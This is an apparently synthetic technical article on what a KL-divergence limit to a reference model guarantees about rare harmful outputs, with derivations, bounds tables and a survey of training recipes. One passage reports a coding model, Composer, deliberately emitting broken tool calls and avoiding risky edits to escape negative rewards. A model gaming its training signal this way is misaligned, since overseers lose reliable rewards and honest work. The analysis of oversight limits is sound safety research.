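# What a KL-divergence limit to a reference model guarantees about rare harmful outputs

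## What does it mean to hold a model close to a reference?

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Developers use it in training to keep a language model close to a reference, which is a frozen copy of the model from an earlier stage. They train a second copy and penalize it for departing from the reference. They do this mainly in reinforcement learning, where a scoring rule rates the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

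Keeping the new model close to the frozen one may also help with safety. If the frozen model almost never produces some harmful output, the new model may almost never produce it either, depending on what "close" means and how rare the output is.

### Probabilities of whole outputs

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and a sampling program draws one. The probability of a whole output is the product of these next-token probabilities (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 make an output with probability 0.1, and a thousand tokens with probability 0.9 each make one with probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. Because any particular long output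 is extremely unlikely, it is more useful to discuss the probability of a set of outputs, such as all answers that contain a working computer virus.

A model seen this way, as a probability distribution over outputs given an input, is a policy. The reference model is the fixed model to which developers compare the policy. Write π(y) for the policy's probability of an output y on some prompt, and π₀(y) for the reference model's. The likelihood ratio of y is π(y)/π₀(y), and the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm over the policy's own outputs:

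KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat; one bit is 0.693 nats.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs, a refusal and a harmful answer. The reference model refuses 99 times in 100, and the policy refuses 90 times in 100. The likelihood ratio of policy to reference is 0.10/0.01 = 10 for the harmful answer, with a natural logarithm of 2.303, and 0.90/0.99 for the refusal, with a logarithm of −0.095. The KL divergence is the sum of these logarithms, each weighted by the policy's probability of that output. It comes to 0.10 × 2.303 − 0.90 × 0.095, or about 0.144 nats, when the policy gives the harmful answer ten times as often as the reference.

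Swapping the two distributions changes the result. KL(π₀‖π), which averages over the reference model's outputs, comes to 0.071 nats for the same pair. The gap is widest at zero. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a penalty on KL(π‖π₀) makes it impossible for the policy to give any probability to an output that has none under the reference model, since the divergence would be infinite. The opposite direction contains no such prohibition: a policy that gives the harmful answer one time in ten, where the reference model never does, has a KL(π₀‖π) of only 0.105 nats. (Actual language models give almost every output some tiny probability, so the prohibition seldom applies literally.)

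Both directions are useful. Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, adapted an image-captioning model to a single human partner while the two played a game, and penalised KL(initial model‖adapted model) on unrelated images. That direction penalises the adapted model for no longer doing things the initial model did, so it is suitable when the worry is forgetting. Reinforcement learning on language models normally uses KL(policy‖reference), and from here on "KL divergence" means that direction unless stated otherwise.

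### Why developers anchor

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied the method to models that generate sequences in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a network on existing melodies, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following music theory rules while penalising divergence from a fixed copy of the original network. They also used this approach to generate molecules. Their rewards were incomplete, and they wanted to correct certain properties of the output without overwriting what the network had learned from data.

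Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Human labellers chose the best of four continuations, and a reward model (a network trained to predict such choices) scored the policy's text. The penalty was meant to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid, and to keep the text coherent and on topic. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a per-token version of the penalty for OpenAI's InstructGPT models to mitigate "overoptimization of the reward model".

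Reward models need this protection because they learn from limited data and make errors outside it. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and had them score the same answers from 1 to 20. On safety prompts, the median variance among the ten was 5.14, the highest of the four prompt sets tested and equivalent to a standard deviation of more than two points. Some of this variance, but not all, comes from constant offsets between models, which cancel when one compares two answers to the same prompt. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes limiting the consequences of reward errors as the penalty's main purpose.

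The other reason is to prevent forgetting. A model that keeps training on a narrow set of tasks can lose abilities those tasks don't use. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an objective without the penalty doesn't refer to the original model, so training can cause catastrophic forgetting. The penalty doesn't fully solve this problem. Ouyang and colleagues still saw performance fall on public language benchmarks, and they mixed some of the original pretraining data back into training to reverse the decline.

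None of these authors introduced the penalty to bound the probability of a rare harmful output. That use came later and requires more of the method.

### Penalties, budgets and averages

Ziegler and colleagues train a policy π to maximise the reward minus β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π₀ is the reference model and β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat. This is a KL penalty. It sets no upper limit on divergence, so the policy can move any distance from the reference if the extra reward outweighs the penalty. A KL budget is a hard upper limit, written ε here, and training maximises the reward subject to a divergence of at most ε. Banerjee and colleagues state the problem with a budget, although most training code implements a penalty.

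A penalty indirectly limits divergence. The reference model has zero penalty, so a policy that beats it on the penalised objective must have gained at least β times its divergence in reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most 1/β, which is 10 nats for a coefficient of 0.1 and 1,000 nats for a coefficient of 0.001. In the two-output example, making the harmful answer certain takes 4.6 nats, which is within both limits.

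The coefficient β also does not determine a run's final divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore used a controller that raised or lowered β, by at most 2 per cent per step, to steer the divergence towards a target such as 8 nats. The policy can still overshoot this target, so it is not a hard limit.

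Those 8 nats were a sequence-level divergence over a whole continuation of 24 tokens, an average of a third of a nat per token. A per-token divergence compares the two models' next-token distributions at one point in a text. A reported "KL" can be either. The code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sums the tokens' log-probabilities over the whole sequence, while *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model for materials chemistry, divides by the number of tokens. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over an output of 1,000 tokens.

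The KL limit in Banerjee and colleagues' formulation applies to the average divergence over all prompts, weighted by how often each one occurs. The average can be 0.01 nats even if the divergence is 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand and zero on the rest. A limit on every prompt would be much stronger, but training that averages the divergence over sampled prompts does not enforce one.

### Who still uses a penalty

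*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used an open recipe typical of that year. It penalized each token's KL divergence from the model at the start of reinforcement learning, with a fixed coefficient of 0.05, lowered to 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models. Reports from the past year show no typical recipe.

Three of them keep a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference. *ReviewGuard* (2026) trains a model to assist with peer review, *Clearing the FoG* (2026) trains agents that search knowledge graphs, and *Euston* (2026) trains a model to avoid mathematical sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false claim. Their penalty coefficients span a factor of 100. *Euston* describes its coefficient as low and says it leaves the policy substantial freedom to move away from the reference.

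Other papers penalise divergence from a reference that changes during training. *ReNCE* (2026) uses the policy before the latest update as the first argument of the divergence. The controlled experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) use the snapshot that generated the current batch of outputs. Removing that penalty made training collapse when rewards were sparse, but its role was to keep each update stable. A policy can keep such a divergence small at every step and still end up far from where it began.

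Some runs use no KL penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the reference model because two H100 chips could not hold both networks in memory. *DeepTool* (2026) includes a KL term in its published objective but lists its coefficient as 0.0 in its table of settings, so the formula alone doesn't show whether a run used the penalty.

| Report | Model the policy is compared with | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|
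| *ReviewGuard* | fixed, from the previous training stage | 0.1 |
| *Clearing the FoG* | fixed, from supervised fine-tuning | 0.03 |
| *Euston* | reference model | 0.001 |
| *Target Policy Optimization* | recent snapshot of the policy | 0.04 |
| *ReNCE* | policy before the latest update | 0.001 at first, then adjusted |
| *DeepTool* | reference model, in the formula only | 0.0 |
| *Aryabhata 2* | none | no term |

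According to *Learn from the Gap* (2026), many recent works omit the KL term because they use clipping. Clipping, which is part of the common training algorithms, removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction within one update. It is a poor substitute for a penalty towards the reference, because it compares the policy with a recent version of itself. *DeepTool* presents clipping as a guard against deviation from the reference policy, but the ratio it clips does not include the reference model. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) is more explicit that its penalty is towards the model currently generating outputs, and it does not consider a penalty towards the reference.

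Among large developers, the Chinese company DeepSeek has documented its choices best. The objective in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps a penalty towards a reference model, averaged over the tokens of each output. The penalty's strength varies by domain, and for mathematics a weak penalty, or none, could give better results. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained separate specialist models by reinforcement learning, with settings close to its earlier ones. It then merged them by training a single student model to minimise its KL divergence from more than ten of these specialists. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) follows the same broad recipe of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation. The divergence in the merging stage runs in the usual direction, from the model in training to a fixed one. But the fixed models were themselves trained by reinforcement learning, so the student's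 closeness to them implies little about how close it is to any earlier model.

A model's divergence from a fixed reference policy may not level off during training, even when developers track it. In the training curves of *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented language model, the divergence grows gradually over the run as the reward rises.

### A system that learns from its users

The case for a limit is strongest when a model keeps changing after release. Composer, a model in the coding tool Cursor, is one example. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe its training cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns the users' reactions into rewards, and updates all the weights. It then runs a set of evaluations and deploys the new version if they show no significant regression. Cursor can release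 a new version as often as every five hours. It trained Tab, an earlier model for code suggestions, the same way, and needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather the data for the next step.

Jackson and colleagues disclose three safeguards: the evaluations, monitoring, and the use of fresh data from the version being trained, which they say lowers the risk of over-optimising. They mention no reference model and no limit on divergence, either per update or in total. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) does describe using a KL divergence "for regularization" in the main reinforcement learning stage, which runs in simulated sessions before release. Its description of the algorithm gives no coefficient and does not identify the reference model.

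Composer's training went wrong in two ways. The model began to emit deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the pipeline discarded those cases and they never received a negative reward. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Monitoring caught the second problem because the share of responses with edits was falling. A change in something that happens once in a million sessions would not noticeably affect an average like that.

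### The question

A limit on divergence may help cover harms that monitoring misses, but it is not stated in terms of risk. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an operator wants to keep the risk of harm below a stated level, while the training algorithm takes a divergence budget or a penalty weight, and people generally find the right value by trial and error. Divergence also doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

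For a single prompt, the harmful event E is the set of all outputs that count as harmful. E might contain every answer with a usable recipe for a nerve agent, or every agent session that deletes a customer's database. The reference rate p is the probability that the reference model produces an output in E, which might be one in a million. The most favourable kind of limit is a hard budget of ε nats on the sequence-level divergence KL(policy‖reference) for that prompt. The ceiling q is the highest probability that any policy within this budget can give E. How large is q, given p and ε?

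## What does a KL limit guarantee about a rare event?

If the reference rate is one in a million, a KL limit of 0.1 nats allows a rate of at most about 1.2 per cent, which is 12,000 times the reference rate. That limit is low compared with what is used in practice. Ziegler and colleagues targeted 8 nats in some of their runs, and a hard limit of 8 nats would allow a rate of up to 63 per cent.

Both figures come from an exact formula that takes only a few lines to derive. Pinsker's inequality, the best-known bound relating KL divergence to the probability of an event, is simpler but nearly useless for rare events.

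### Pinsker's inequality

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Pinsker's inequality is an upper limit on that distance, and therefore on the rise in the probability of a harmful event E:

q − p ≤ √(ε/2)

Pinsker proved a weaker form of the inequality in 1964, and Kullback, Csiszár and Kemperman independently proved it with the best possible constant (Canonne, 2022, *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*).

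With ε = 0.1, the right-hand side of Pinsker's inequality is 0.224, or about 22 percentage points. This is a good estimate for an event with even odds under the reference, since the policy can raise its probability from 50 to 72 per cent within 0.1 nats. For an event with a reference rate of one in a million, the inequality also allows an increase of 22 points, although the true maximum probability is 1.2 per cent. The bound is additive and does not depend on p, so it would be the same for an event that the reference produces once in a trillion outputs.

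Pinsker's inequality is just as poor for choosing a budget. Suppose an operator wants to be sure that the probability of a one-in-a-million event at most doubles, which means it can rise by at most 10⁻⁶. Under Pinsker's inequality, guaranteeing this requires a budget of 2 × 10⁻¹² nats. By the exact formula, a budget of 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ nats, almost 200,000 times as large, also guarantees it.

The proof shows where the information goes missing. For two distributions over just two outcomes, harmful and not, Canonne writes the divergence as an integral. In the notation used here it is

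∫ (q − x) / (x(1 − x)) dx, from x = p to x = q

The product x(1 − x) is at most 1/4, so replacing it with 1/4 can only make the integral smaller. The new integral equals 2(q − p)², which gives Pinsker's inequality. The replacement loses little accuracy when x is near one half, where the product is about 1/4. But at x = 10⁻⁶ the factor 1/(x(1 − x)) is about a million, and the replacement reduces it to 4.

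There is a second problem at large budgets. Probabilities never differ by more than 1, while √(ε/2) grows without limit. Canonne calls the inequality "totally and utterly useless" above 2 nats, where it no longer excludes anything. The Bretagnolle-Huber bound fixes this:

q − p ≤ √(1 − e^(−ε))

The Bretagnolle-Huber bound stays below 1 for every finite ε, and Canonne shows that it is never more than √2 times Pinsker's. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality is tighter up to 1.594 nats and the Bretagnolle-Huber bound is tighter beyond that. But the Bretagnolle-Huber bound is also additive, allowing a change of up to 31 percentage points at 0.1 nats and 99.998 percentage points at 10 nats for every p.

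No other bound on total variation distance that uses only the divergence would help. Koolen (2020) computed the smallest such bound in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*, and near zero divergence it coincides with Pinsker's. A bound on total variation has to hold for all events at once, including those with even odds, for which 22 points is about right. A useful bound for rare events therefore has to include p.

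### The exact ceiling

Put every possible output into one of two groups, according to whether it belongs to E. The policy's probability of a particular harmful output y is then q, the probability of landing in E at all, times the probability of y given that the output is in E. The same holds for the reference with p in place of q. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio therefore splits into two parts:

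ln( π(y)/π₀(y) ) = ln(q/p) + ln( π(y|E)/π₀(y|E) )

Outputs outside E split in the same way, with (1 − q)/(1 − p) in place of q/p. Averaging over the policy's outputs gives the whole divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + q·D₁ + (1 − q)·D₂

Here D₁ is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions among harmful outputs only, and D₂ is the same among all other outputs. Neither can be negative, since no KL divergence is. Dropping them leaves an inequality that every policy within the budget must satisfy:

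q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the binary KL divergence, which is the divergence between two biased coins that land on "harmful" with probabilities q and p. In the earlier example, the model had only two possible outputs, and raising the probability of the harmful one from 1 to 10 per cent gave a divergence of 0.144 nats. A real model has many ways to refuse or comply, so the same rise requires a divergence of at least 0.144 nats, and more if the policy also changes its wording.

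This step is a case of the data-processing inequality. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) describes the general principle that transforming data cannot make two distributions easier to distinguish. The transformation here replaces each output with a yes or no for whether it is in E. The inequality holds for any choice of E, as long as p and q refer to the same E.

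The ceiling is the largest q that satisfies the inequality. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026), which uses the same quantity for a worst-case environment, states that the binary divergence is zero at q = p, rises strictly from there, and reaches ln(1/p) at q = 1. So if ε is less than ln(1/p), the divergence equals ε at exactly one q above p, and that q is the ceiling. It has no algebraic formula, but a computer can find it quickly by trying values of q and narrowing the range. If ε is ln(1/p) or more, the ceiling is 1 and the limit guarantees nothing about E.

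No argument from p and ε alone can give a lower ceiling, because some policy reaches this one. We can construct it by multiplying the reference probability of every harmful output by q/p and that of every other output by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The new probabilities add up to q inside E and 1 − q outside, so they form a proper distribution. Within each group the outputs keep their relative frequencies, so D₁ and D₂ are both zero and the divergence equals the binary divergence exactly. When q is at the ceiling, this divergence equals ε, so the policy is within the KL limit.

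For p = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.1, this policy multiplies the probability of each harmful output by about 11,900 and that of every other output by 0.988. Harmless outputs make up 98.8 per cent of the total and occur in the same relative proportions as under the reference model. A language model could in principle represent this policy, since any distribution over finite texts has a matching set of next-token probabilities. Establishing a lower ceiling would require evidence beyond p and ε, such as evidence about whether training would produce such a policy.

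Statisticians already use this formula in distributionally robust learning, where the aim is to do well on the worst data distribution within some distance of the observed one. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026) state the ceiling in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, and they credit earlier researchers with showing that the worst case depends on an event only through its original probability. A given KL budget therefore sets the same ceiling for nerve-agent recipes as for any harmless output that the reference model produces equally often.

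### The ceiling in numbers

The table gives the exact ceiling for four reference rates and four budgets. The last column is ln(1/p), the budget at which the policy can make the event certain.

| Reference rate p | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | Cost of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | 2.7% | 10.9% | 43% | 100% | 3.9 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.27% | 3.7% | 22% | 100% | 6.9 nats |
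| 1 in a million | 0.023% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% | 13.8 nats |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0096% | 0.68% | 5.9% | 52% | 20.7 nats |

The top left entry is a useful guarantee. If the reference gives some mildly bad answer 2 per cent of the time, a budget of 0.001 nats keeps the policy below 2.7 per cent. An operator who can live with 2 per cent can probably live with 2.7. (Pinsker's inequality gives 4.2 per cent here, so even it isn't hopeless for common harms.)

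Further down the same column, the ceiling becomes a larger multiple of the reference rate p as the event gets rarer. The ceiling is 2.7 times p for a one-in-a-thousand event, 226 times for one in a million, and more than 95,000 times for one in a billion. At 0.1 nats, the multiple for a one-in-a-billion event is almost seven million.

The divergence stays small because it weights each output's log-ratio by how often the policy produces that output. Raising a harmful output's probability 11,900-fold gives it a log-ratio of 9.4 nats, but the policy produces harmful outputs only 1.19 per cent of the time, so they contribute 0.0119 × 9.4, or 0.112 nats. The other outputs are slightly less likely than under the reference model, which subtracts 0.012 nats and brings the total to 0.1 nats.

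A safer reference therefore helps little. If a developer lowers the reference's rate from one in a million to one in a trillion, the ceiling with a budget of 0.1 nats falls from 1.2 to 0.47 per cent, a factor of only about two and a half. Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove that, for a fixed budget ε, the ceiling behaves like ε/ln(1/p) as the reference's rate p shrinks, so it approaches zero slowly. They contrast this with a family of other divergences, under which the ceiling falls much faster, as a power of p.

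To keep the ceiling near the reference rate, the budget itself has to be about as small as that rate. Write r for the multiple q/p. When both probabilities are small, the binary divergence is very nearly

p · (r ln r − r + 1)

so the required budget is proportional to p. Guaranteeing that a rare event at most doubles takes a budget of 0.39p. A budget equal to p allows a multiple of e, about 2.7, which is why that number appears in the second row of the table. Guaranteeing at most a tenfold rise takes 14p, and a hundredfold rise 362p. For p = 10⁻⁶, then, keeping q below 10⁻⁵ needs a budget of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats. The 8-nat target is more than half a million times larger.

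One can also fix the KL budget and the target rate, then calculate how rare the harmful output must be under the reference model. Hu, Hong and So (2013) took this approach to a related problem in robust optimisation. They showed that a limit on the worst-case probability is equivalent to a stricter limit on the probability under the original distribution. With a KL budget of 0.1 nats, guaranteeing a rate below 1 per cent requires a reference rate below 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. Guaranteeing a rate below 0.1 per cent requires a reference rate below about 10⁻⁴⁷, and for one in 100,000 it must be below about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁸. Testing could not establish rates as low as the last two, and there is no reason to expect a language model to have such a low rate for a broad category of harm.

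### A simpler formula

For a quick check without a computer, there is a bound in closed form:

q ≤ (ε + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

Gerchinovitz and colleagues derive the bound q ≤ (ε + ln 2)/ln(1/p) from the binary divergence, which equals q ln(1/p) + (1 − q) ln(1/(1 − p)) + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q). The second term is never negative, so dropping it cannot increase the total. The last two terms sum to minus the entropy of a coin flip, which is at most ln 2, so their sum is at least −ln 2. Since the divergence is at most ε, q ln(1/p) − ln 2 ≤ ε, which rearranges to the bound.

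For p = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10, the formula gives an upper bound of 77 per cent, close to the exact maximum of 76 per cent. The bound is much looser when ε is small, because ln 2 stays in the numerator. At ε = 0 the policy is identical to the reference, so the event's probability is still one in a million, but the formula gives a bound of 5 per cent. Gerchinovitz and colleagues mention a known improvement that replaces ln 2 with ln(2 − p), which helps when p is large but makes almost no difference for rare events.

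They also give a version of Pinsker's inequality that does use p:

q ≤ p + √( ε / max{ln(1/p), 2} )

This bound is based on a 2005 result by Ordentlich and Weinberger. It is the ordinary Pinsker inequality when p is above about 14 per cent, and the logarithm makes it tighter for rarer events. The next table compares these bounds for a one-in-a-million event.

| Upper limit on q, for p = 10⁻⁶ | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
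|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinsker | 2.2% | 22% | 71% | no limit |
| Bretagnolle-Huber | 3.2% | 31% | 80% | 99.998% |
| Pinsker with ln(1/p) | 0.85% | 8.5% | 27% | 85% |
| Closed form | 5.0% | 5.7% | 12% | 77% |
| Exact ceiling | 0.023% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |

All five rows hold for the same policies. The last is the best choice for a safety claim because it requires nothing extra and is the lowest limit that p and ε alone can give. The table omits the approximation ε/ln(1/p) because it is not an upper limit. At 0.1 nats it gives 0.72 per cent, well below the probability a policy can reach.

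The same logarithm turns up by a different route, and this one explains why it is unavoidable. Canonne discusses a formula of Donsker and Varadhan, according to which, for any score f that one assigns to outputs, the policy's average score is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the reference's average of e^f. Give every harmful output a score of λ and everything else a score of zero. The formula then becomes

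λq ≤ ε + ln(1 − p + p·e^λ)

and dividing by λ gives a limit on q. A larger λ shrinks the contribution of the budget, ε/λ, so one would like λ to be enormous. But the reference's term contains e^λ, and once λ passes ln(1/p) that term starts to grow almost as fast as λ itself, which takes the limit on q towards 1. So λ can usefully be about ln(1/p) and not much more, and the budget's contribution can't fall much below ε/ln(1/p). Setting λ to exactly ln(1/p) gives the closed form with ln(2 − p).

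### Do unlikely outputs stay unlikely?

People often justify a KL limit informally by saying that it keeps the policy from doing things the reference would hardly ever do. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), which is otherwise critical of KL limits, says that when very bad outcomes are unlikely under the reference, the method "ensures they remain very unlikely". It explains that the penalty is high when the policy gives substantial probability to an action that has almost none under the reference.

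Whether this is true depends on the budget and on what counts as very unlikely. With a budget of 0.1 nats, a one-in-a-million event stays below 1.2 per cent, which is still unlikely in everyday speech. But over a million sessions, the reference would produce the event about once, and the policy could produce it up to 12,000 times. If the event is an agent deleting a customer's database, an increase that large means the limit has not preserved the reference's low risk.

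With larger budgets, a KL limit does not guarantee that rare outputs stay rare. Cohen and colleagues gave their experimental agents hard budgets of 10 and 20 nats per conversation. They point out that e¹⁰ is about 22,026 when arguing about how rare the agents' behaviour would be among human conversations. A 10-nat budget can also make an output certain if the reference produces it once in 22,026 outputs, and a 20-nat budget can do the same for one it produces once in 485 million.

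The intuition fails because KL divergence averages the log-ratio over all of a policy's outputs. A single harmful output has a large log-ratio, as Cohen and colleagues say, and a policy that produced such outputs most of the time would have a large divergence. But a policy that produces them 1 per cent of the time has only about a hundredth of that divergence. This reduction removes most of the limit's protection against harms that matter even at 1 per cent.

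A KL limit gives substantial protection against some events. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences to which a reward model would give an unusually high score. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2-chat, a chat model from Meta, which is a probability of roughly 10⁻⁵⁸². They calculated that a policy producing this sequence 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats, for a negligible gain in reward. The divergence is this large because that exact sequence is so improbable. But most harms that worry developers could come from many different outputs, whose total probability is far higher. Even for this sequence, a limit of 0.1 nats would allow the policy to produce it about once in 13,000 outputs.

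*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses an extra assumption that makes the informal claim true. The paper compares a model with a "safe" model that never had access to some copyrighted work, to show that the first model is unlikely to reproduce that work. A limit on max divergence bounds the largest likelihood ratio instead of the average, so the probability of any event rises by at most a fixed factor. With a KL limit, the paper also has to assume that the log-ratio is concentrated, meaning that it lies close to its average except with some small probability δ. The event's probability is then at most a fixed factor times the safe model's, plus δ.

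The policy that attains the ceiling shows how much the guarantee depends on δ. With p = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.1, its log-ratio is −0.012 on 98.8 per cent of its outputs and 9.4 on the rest, which are the harmful ones, and the average is 0.1. If we treat the harmful outputs as exceptions, δ is 1.2 per cent. If we instead widen the range to include them, the factor is about 11,900, and multiplying it by p again gives a limit of 1.2 per cent on the harmful event. The assumption helps only if someone has separate evidence that large log-ratios are rarer than the harm they want to exclude, and an average is poor evidence of that.

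Researchers in other fields found the same limitation well before anyone trained a language model this way. In *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013) studied how the estimated probability of a rare event, such as a queue overflowing, changes when the underlying model is slightly wrong. They found that the Donsker-Varadhan formula gives tight bounds for ordinary probabilities but is unhelpful for rare ones, where relative error usually matters and a KL limit controls it badly. They switched to Rényi divergence, which penalises large likelihood ratios more heavily. *What's in a ball?* (2015) examines the choice of divergence for worst-case analysis in areas such as finance and describes KL as, roughly speaking, "too liberal" for the tails of a distribution.

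The informal claim holds without qualification for events to which the reference assigns a probability of exactly zero, but language models seldom assign zero probability. Cohen and colleagues correctly count this as a reason to prefer KL to total variation distance.

### The other direction is weaker

Everything so far concerns KL(policy‖reference). A limit on KL(reference‖policy) leads to a similar inequality, with p and q changing places:

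p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ ε

For a rare event the first term is practically zero, because p multiplies it. The second term is close to −ln(1 − q), and solving for q gives

q ≈ 1 − e^(−ε)

When the KL divergence is taken in the reverse direction, the ceiling on a rare event's probability does not depend on how often the reference model produces it. With a budget of 0.1 nats, the ceiling is 9.5 per cent whether the reference produces the event once in a million outputs, once in a billion, or never. In the usual direction, the ceiling for a one-in-a-million event is 1.2 per cent, about an eighth as high. With a budget of 1 nat, the ceiling for that event is 63 per cent in the reverse direction and 9.5 per cent in the usual one.

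This direction averages over the reference's outputs, so an output that the reference never produces has no weight in the average. New behaviour affects the divergence only by taking probability away from the reference's outputs. If the policy puts 9.5 per cent of its probability on something new, it has 9.5 per cent less for everything else, and the log-ratio on all the reference's outputs shifts by 0.1 nats. The shift is the same whether the new behaviour is harmful, such as giving a nerve-agent recipe, or harmless, such as ending with a proverb.

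For common events, the direction of the KL limit hardly matters. With a reference rate of 2 per cent and a budget of 0.001 nats, the event's probability can rise to at most 2.66 per cent in the usual direction and 2.69 per cent in the other. There is also a technical exception at very large budgets. Once ε reaches ln(1/p), the usual limit allows the event to become certain, while the reversed limit always leaves some probability that it does not happen. For a one-in-a-million event, that remaining probability can be as low as about one in a million at this threshold, so the reversed limit offers no practical protection.

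A reported KL figure is therefore hard to interpret for rare harms unless the report also gives the order of the two models. With the order that Hawkins and colleagues used to prevent forgetting, a new harmful behaviour in one in eleven outputs would add less than 0.1 nats to the divergence, however safe the initial model was.

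## How does divergence add up over a long output?

Per-token divergences add up over an output. If a policy diverges from its reference by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the total divergence over 1,000 tokens is 10 nats. At that divergence, an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference can have a probability of up to 76 per cent under the policy.

### The chain rule

An output's probability is a product of next-token probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios:

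ln( π(y)/π₀(y) ) = Σₜ ln( π(yₜ | y₍<t₎) / π₀(yₜ | y₍<t₎) )

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and y₍<t₎ is the prompt and all the text before it. To get the KL divergence, average both sides over the policy's outputs. The left-hand side becomes the sequence-level divergence. For the term at position t, first hold the earlier text fixed and average over the next token, which gives the per-token divergence at that point. Then average over the earlier texts that the policy might have written:

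KL(π‖π₀) = Σₜ E[ per-token divergence after y₍<t₎ ], with y₍<t₎ drawn from the policy

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove it in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* for the opposite order of the two models, and the same steps work for either order. The rule is an equality, and none of its terms can be negative, so a token where the two models agree can't offset one where they differ.

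To get the divergence of a whole output, the per-token divergences must be averaged over earlier text sampled from the policy. Suppose the policy opens with "Sure" 10 per cent of the time and the reference does so 1 per cent of the time, and both otherwise open with "Sorry". The first token then contributes 0.144 nats. Suppose also that the divergence at the second token is 2 nats after "Sure" and zero after "Sorry". Because the policy opens with "Sure" 10 per cent of the time, the second token contributes 0.2 nats, for a total of 0.344. Averaging over text sampled from the reference, where "Sure" appears only 1 per cent of the time, would give 0.164 nats, less than half the true figure.

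### A small average over a thousand tokens

The next table varies the output length and holds the average divergence at 0.01 nats per token. The event's rate under the reference model is one in a million throughout.

| Output length | Sequence-level divergence | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.01 nats | 0.16% |
| 10 tokens | 0.1 nats | 1.2% |
| 100 tokens | 1 nat | 9.5% |
| 1,000 tokens | 10 nats | 76% |
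| 1,382 tokens or more | 13.8 nats or more | 100% |

The table assumes the same reference rate at every length. A longer output usually gives the reference model more chances to produce the event too, and a higher reference rate would raise the ceilings further.

To keep the same guarantee as outputs get longer, a developer has to lower the per-token KL limit in proportion. For example, a total limit of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats keeps an event that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model below one in 100,000. Over 1,000 tokens, that total allows an average of 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ nats per token.

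The ceiling depends only on the total divergence, so it is the same 76 per cent whether ten nats are spread evenly over 1,000 tokens or concentrated at a single token. Calculating it from a per-token average also requires the output's length, and the average doesn't show where the change occurs.

### Agents that act over many turns

An agent's session alternates between text the model writes and results from tools, websites or users. The probability of a session is the product of the model's token probabilities and the environment's response probabilities. Given the same history, the environment's response probabilities are the same whichever model is acting, so they cancel in the likelihood ratio between the policy and the reference model. The session's divergence is therefore the sum of the per-token divergences for the tokens the model writes, averaged over the histories the policy encounters.

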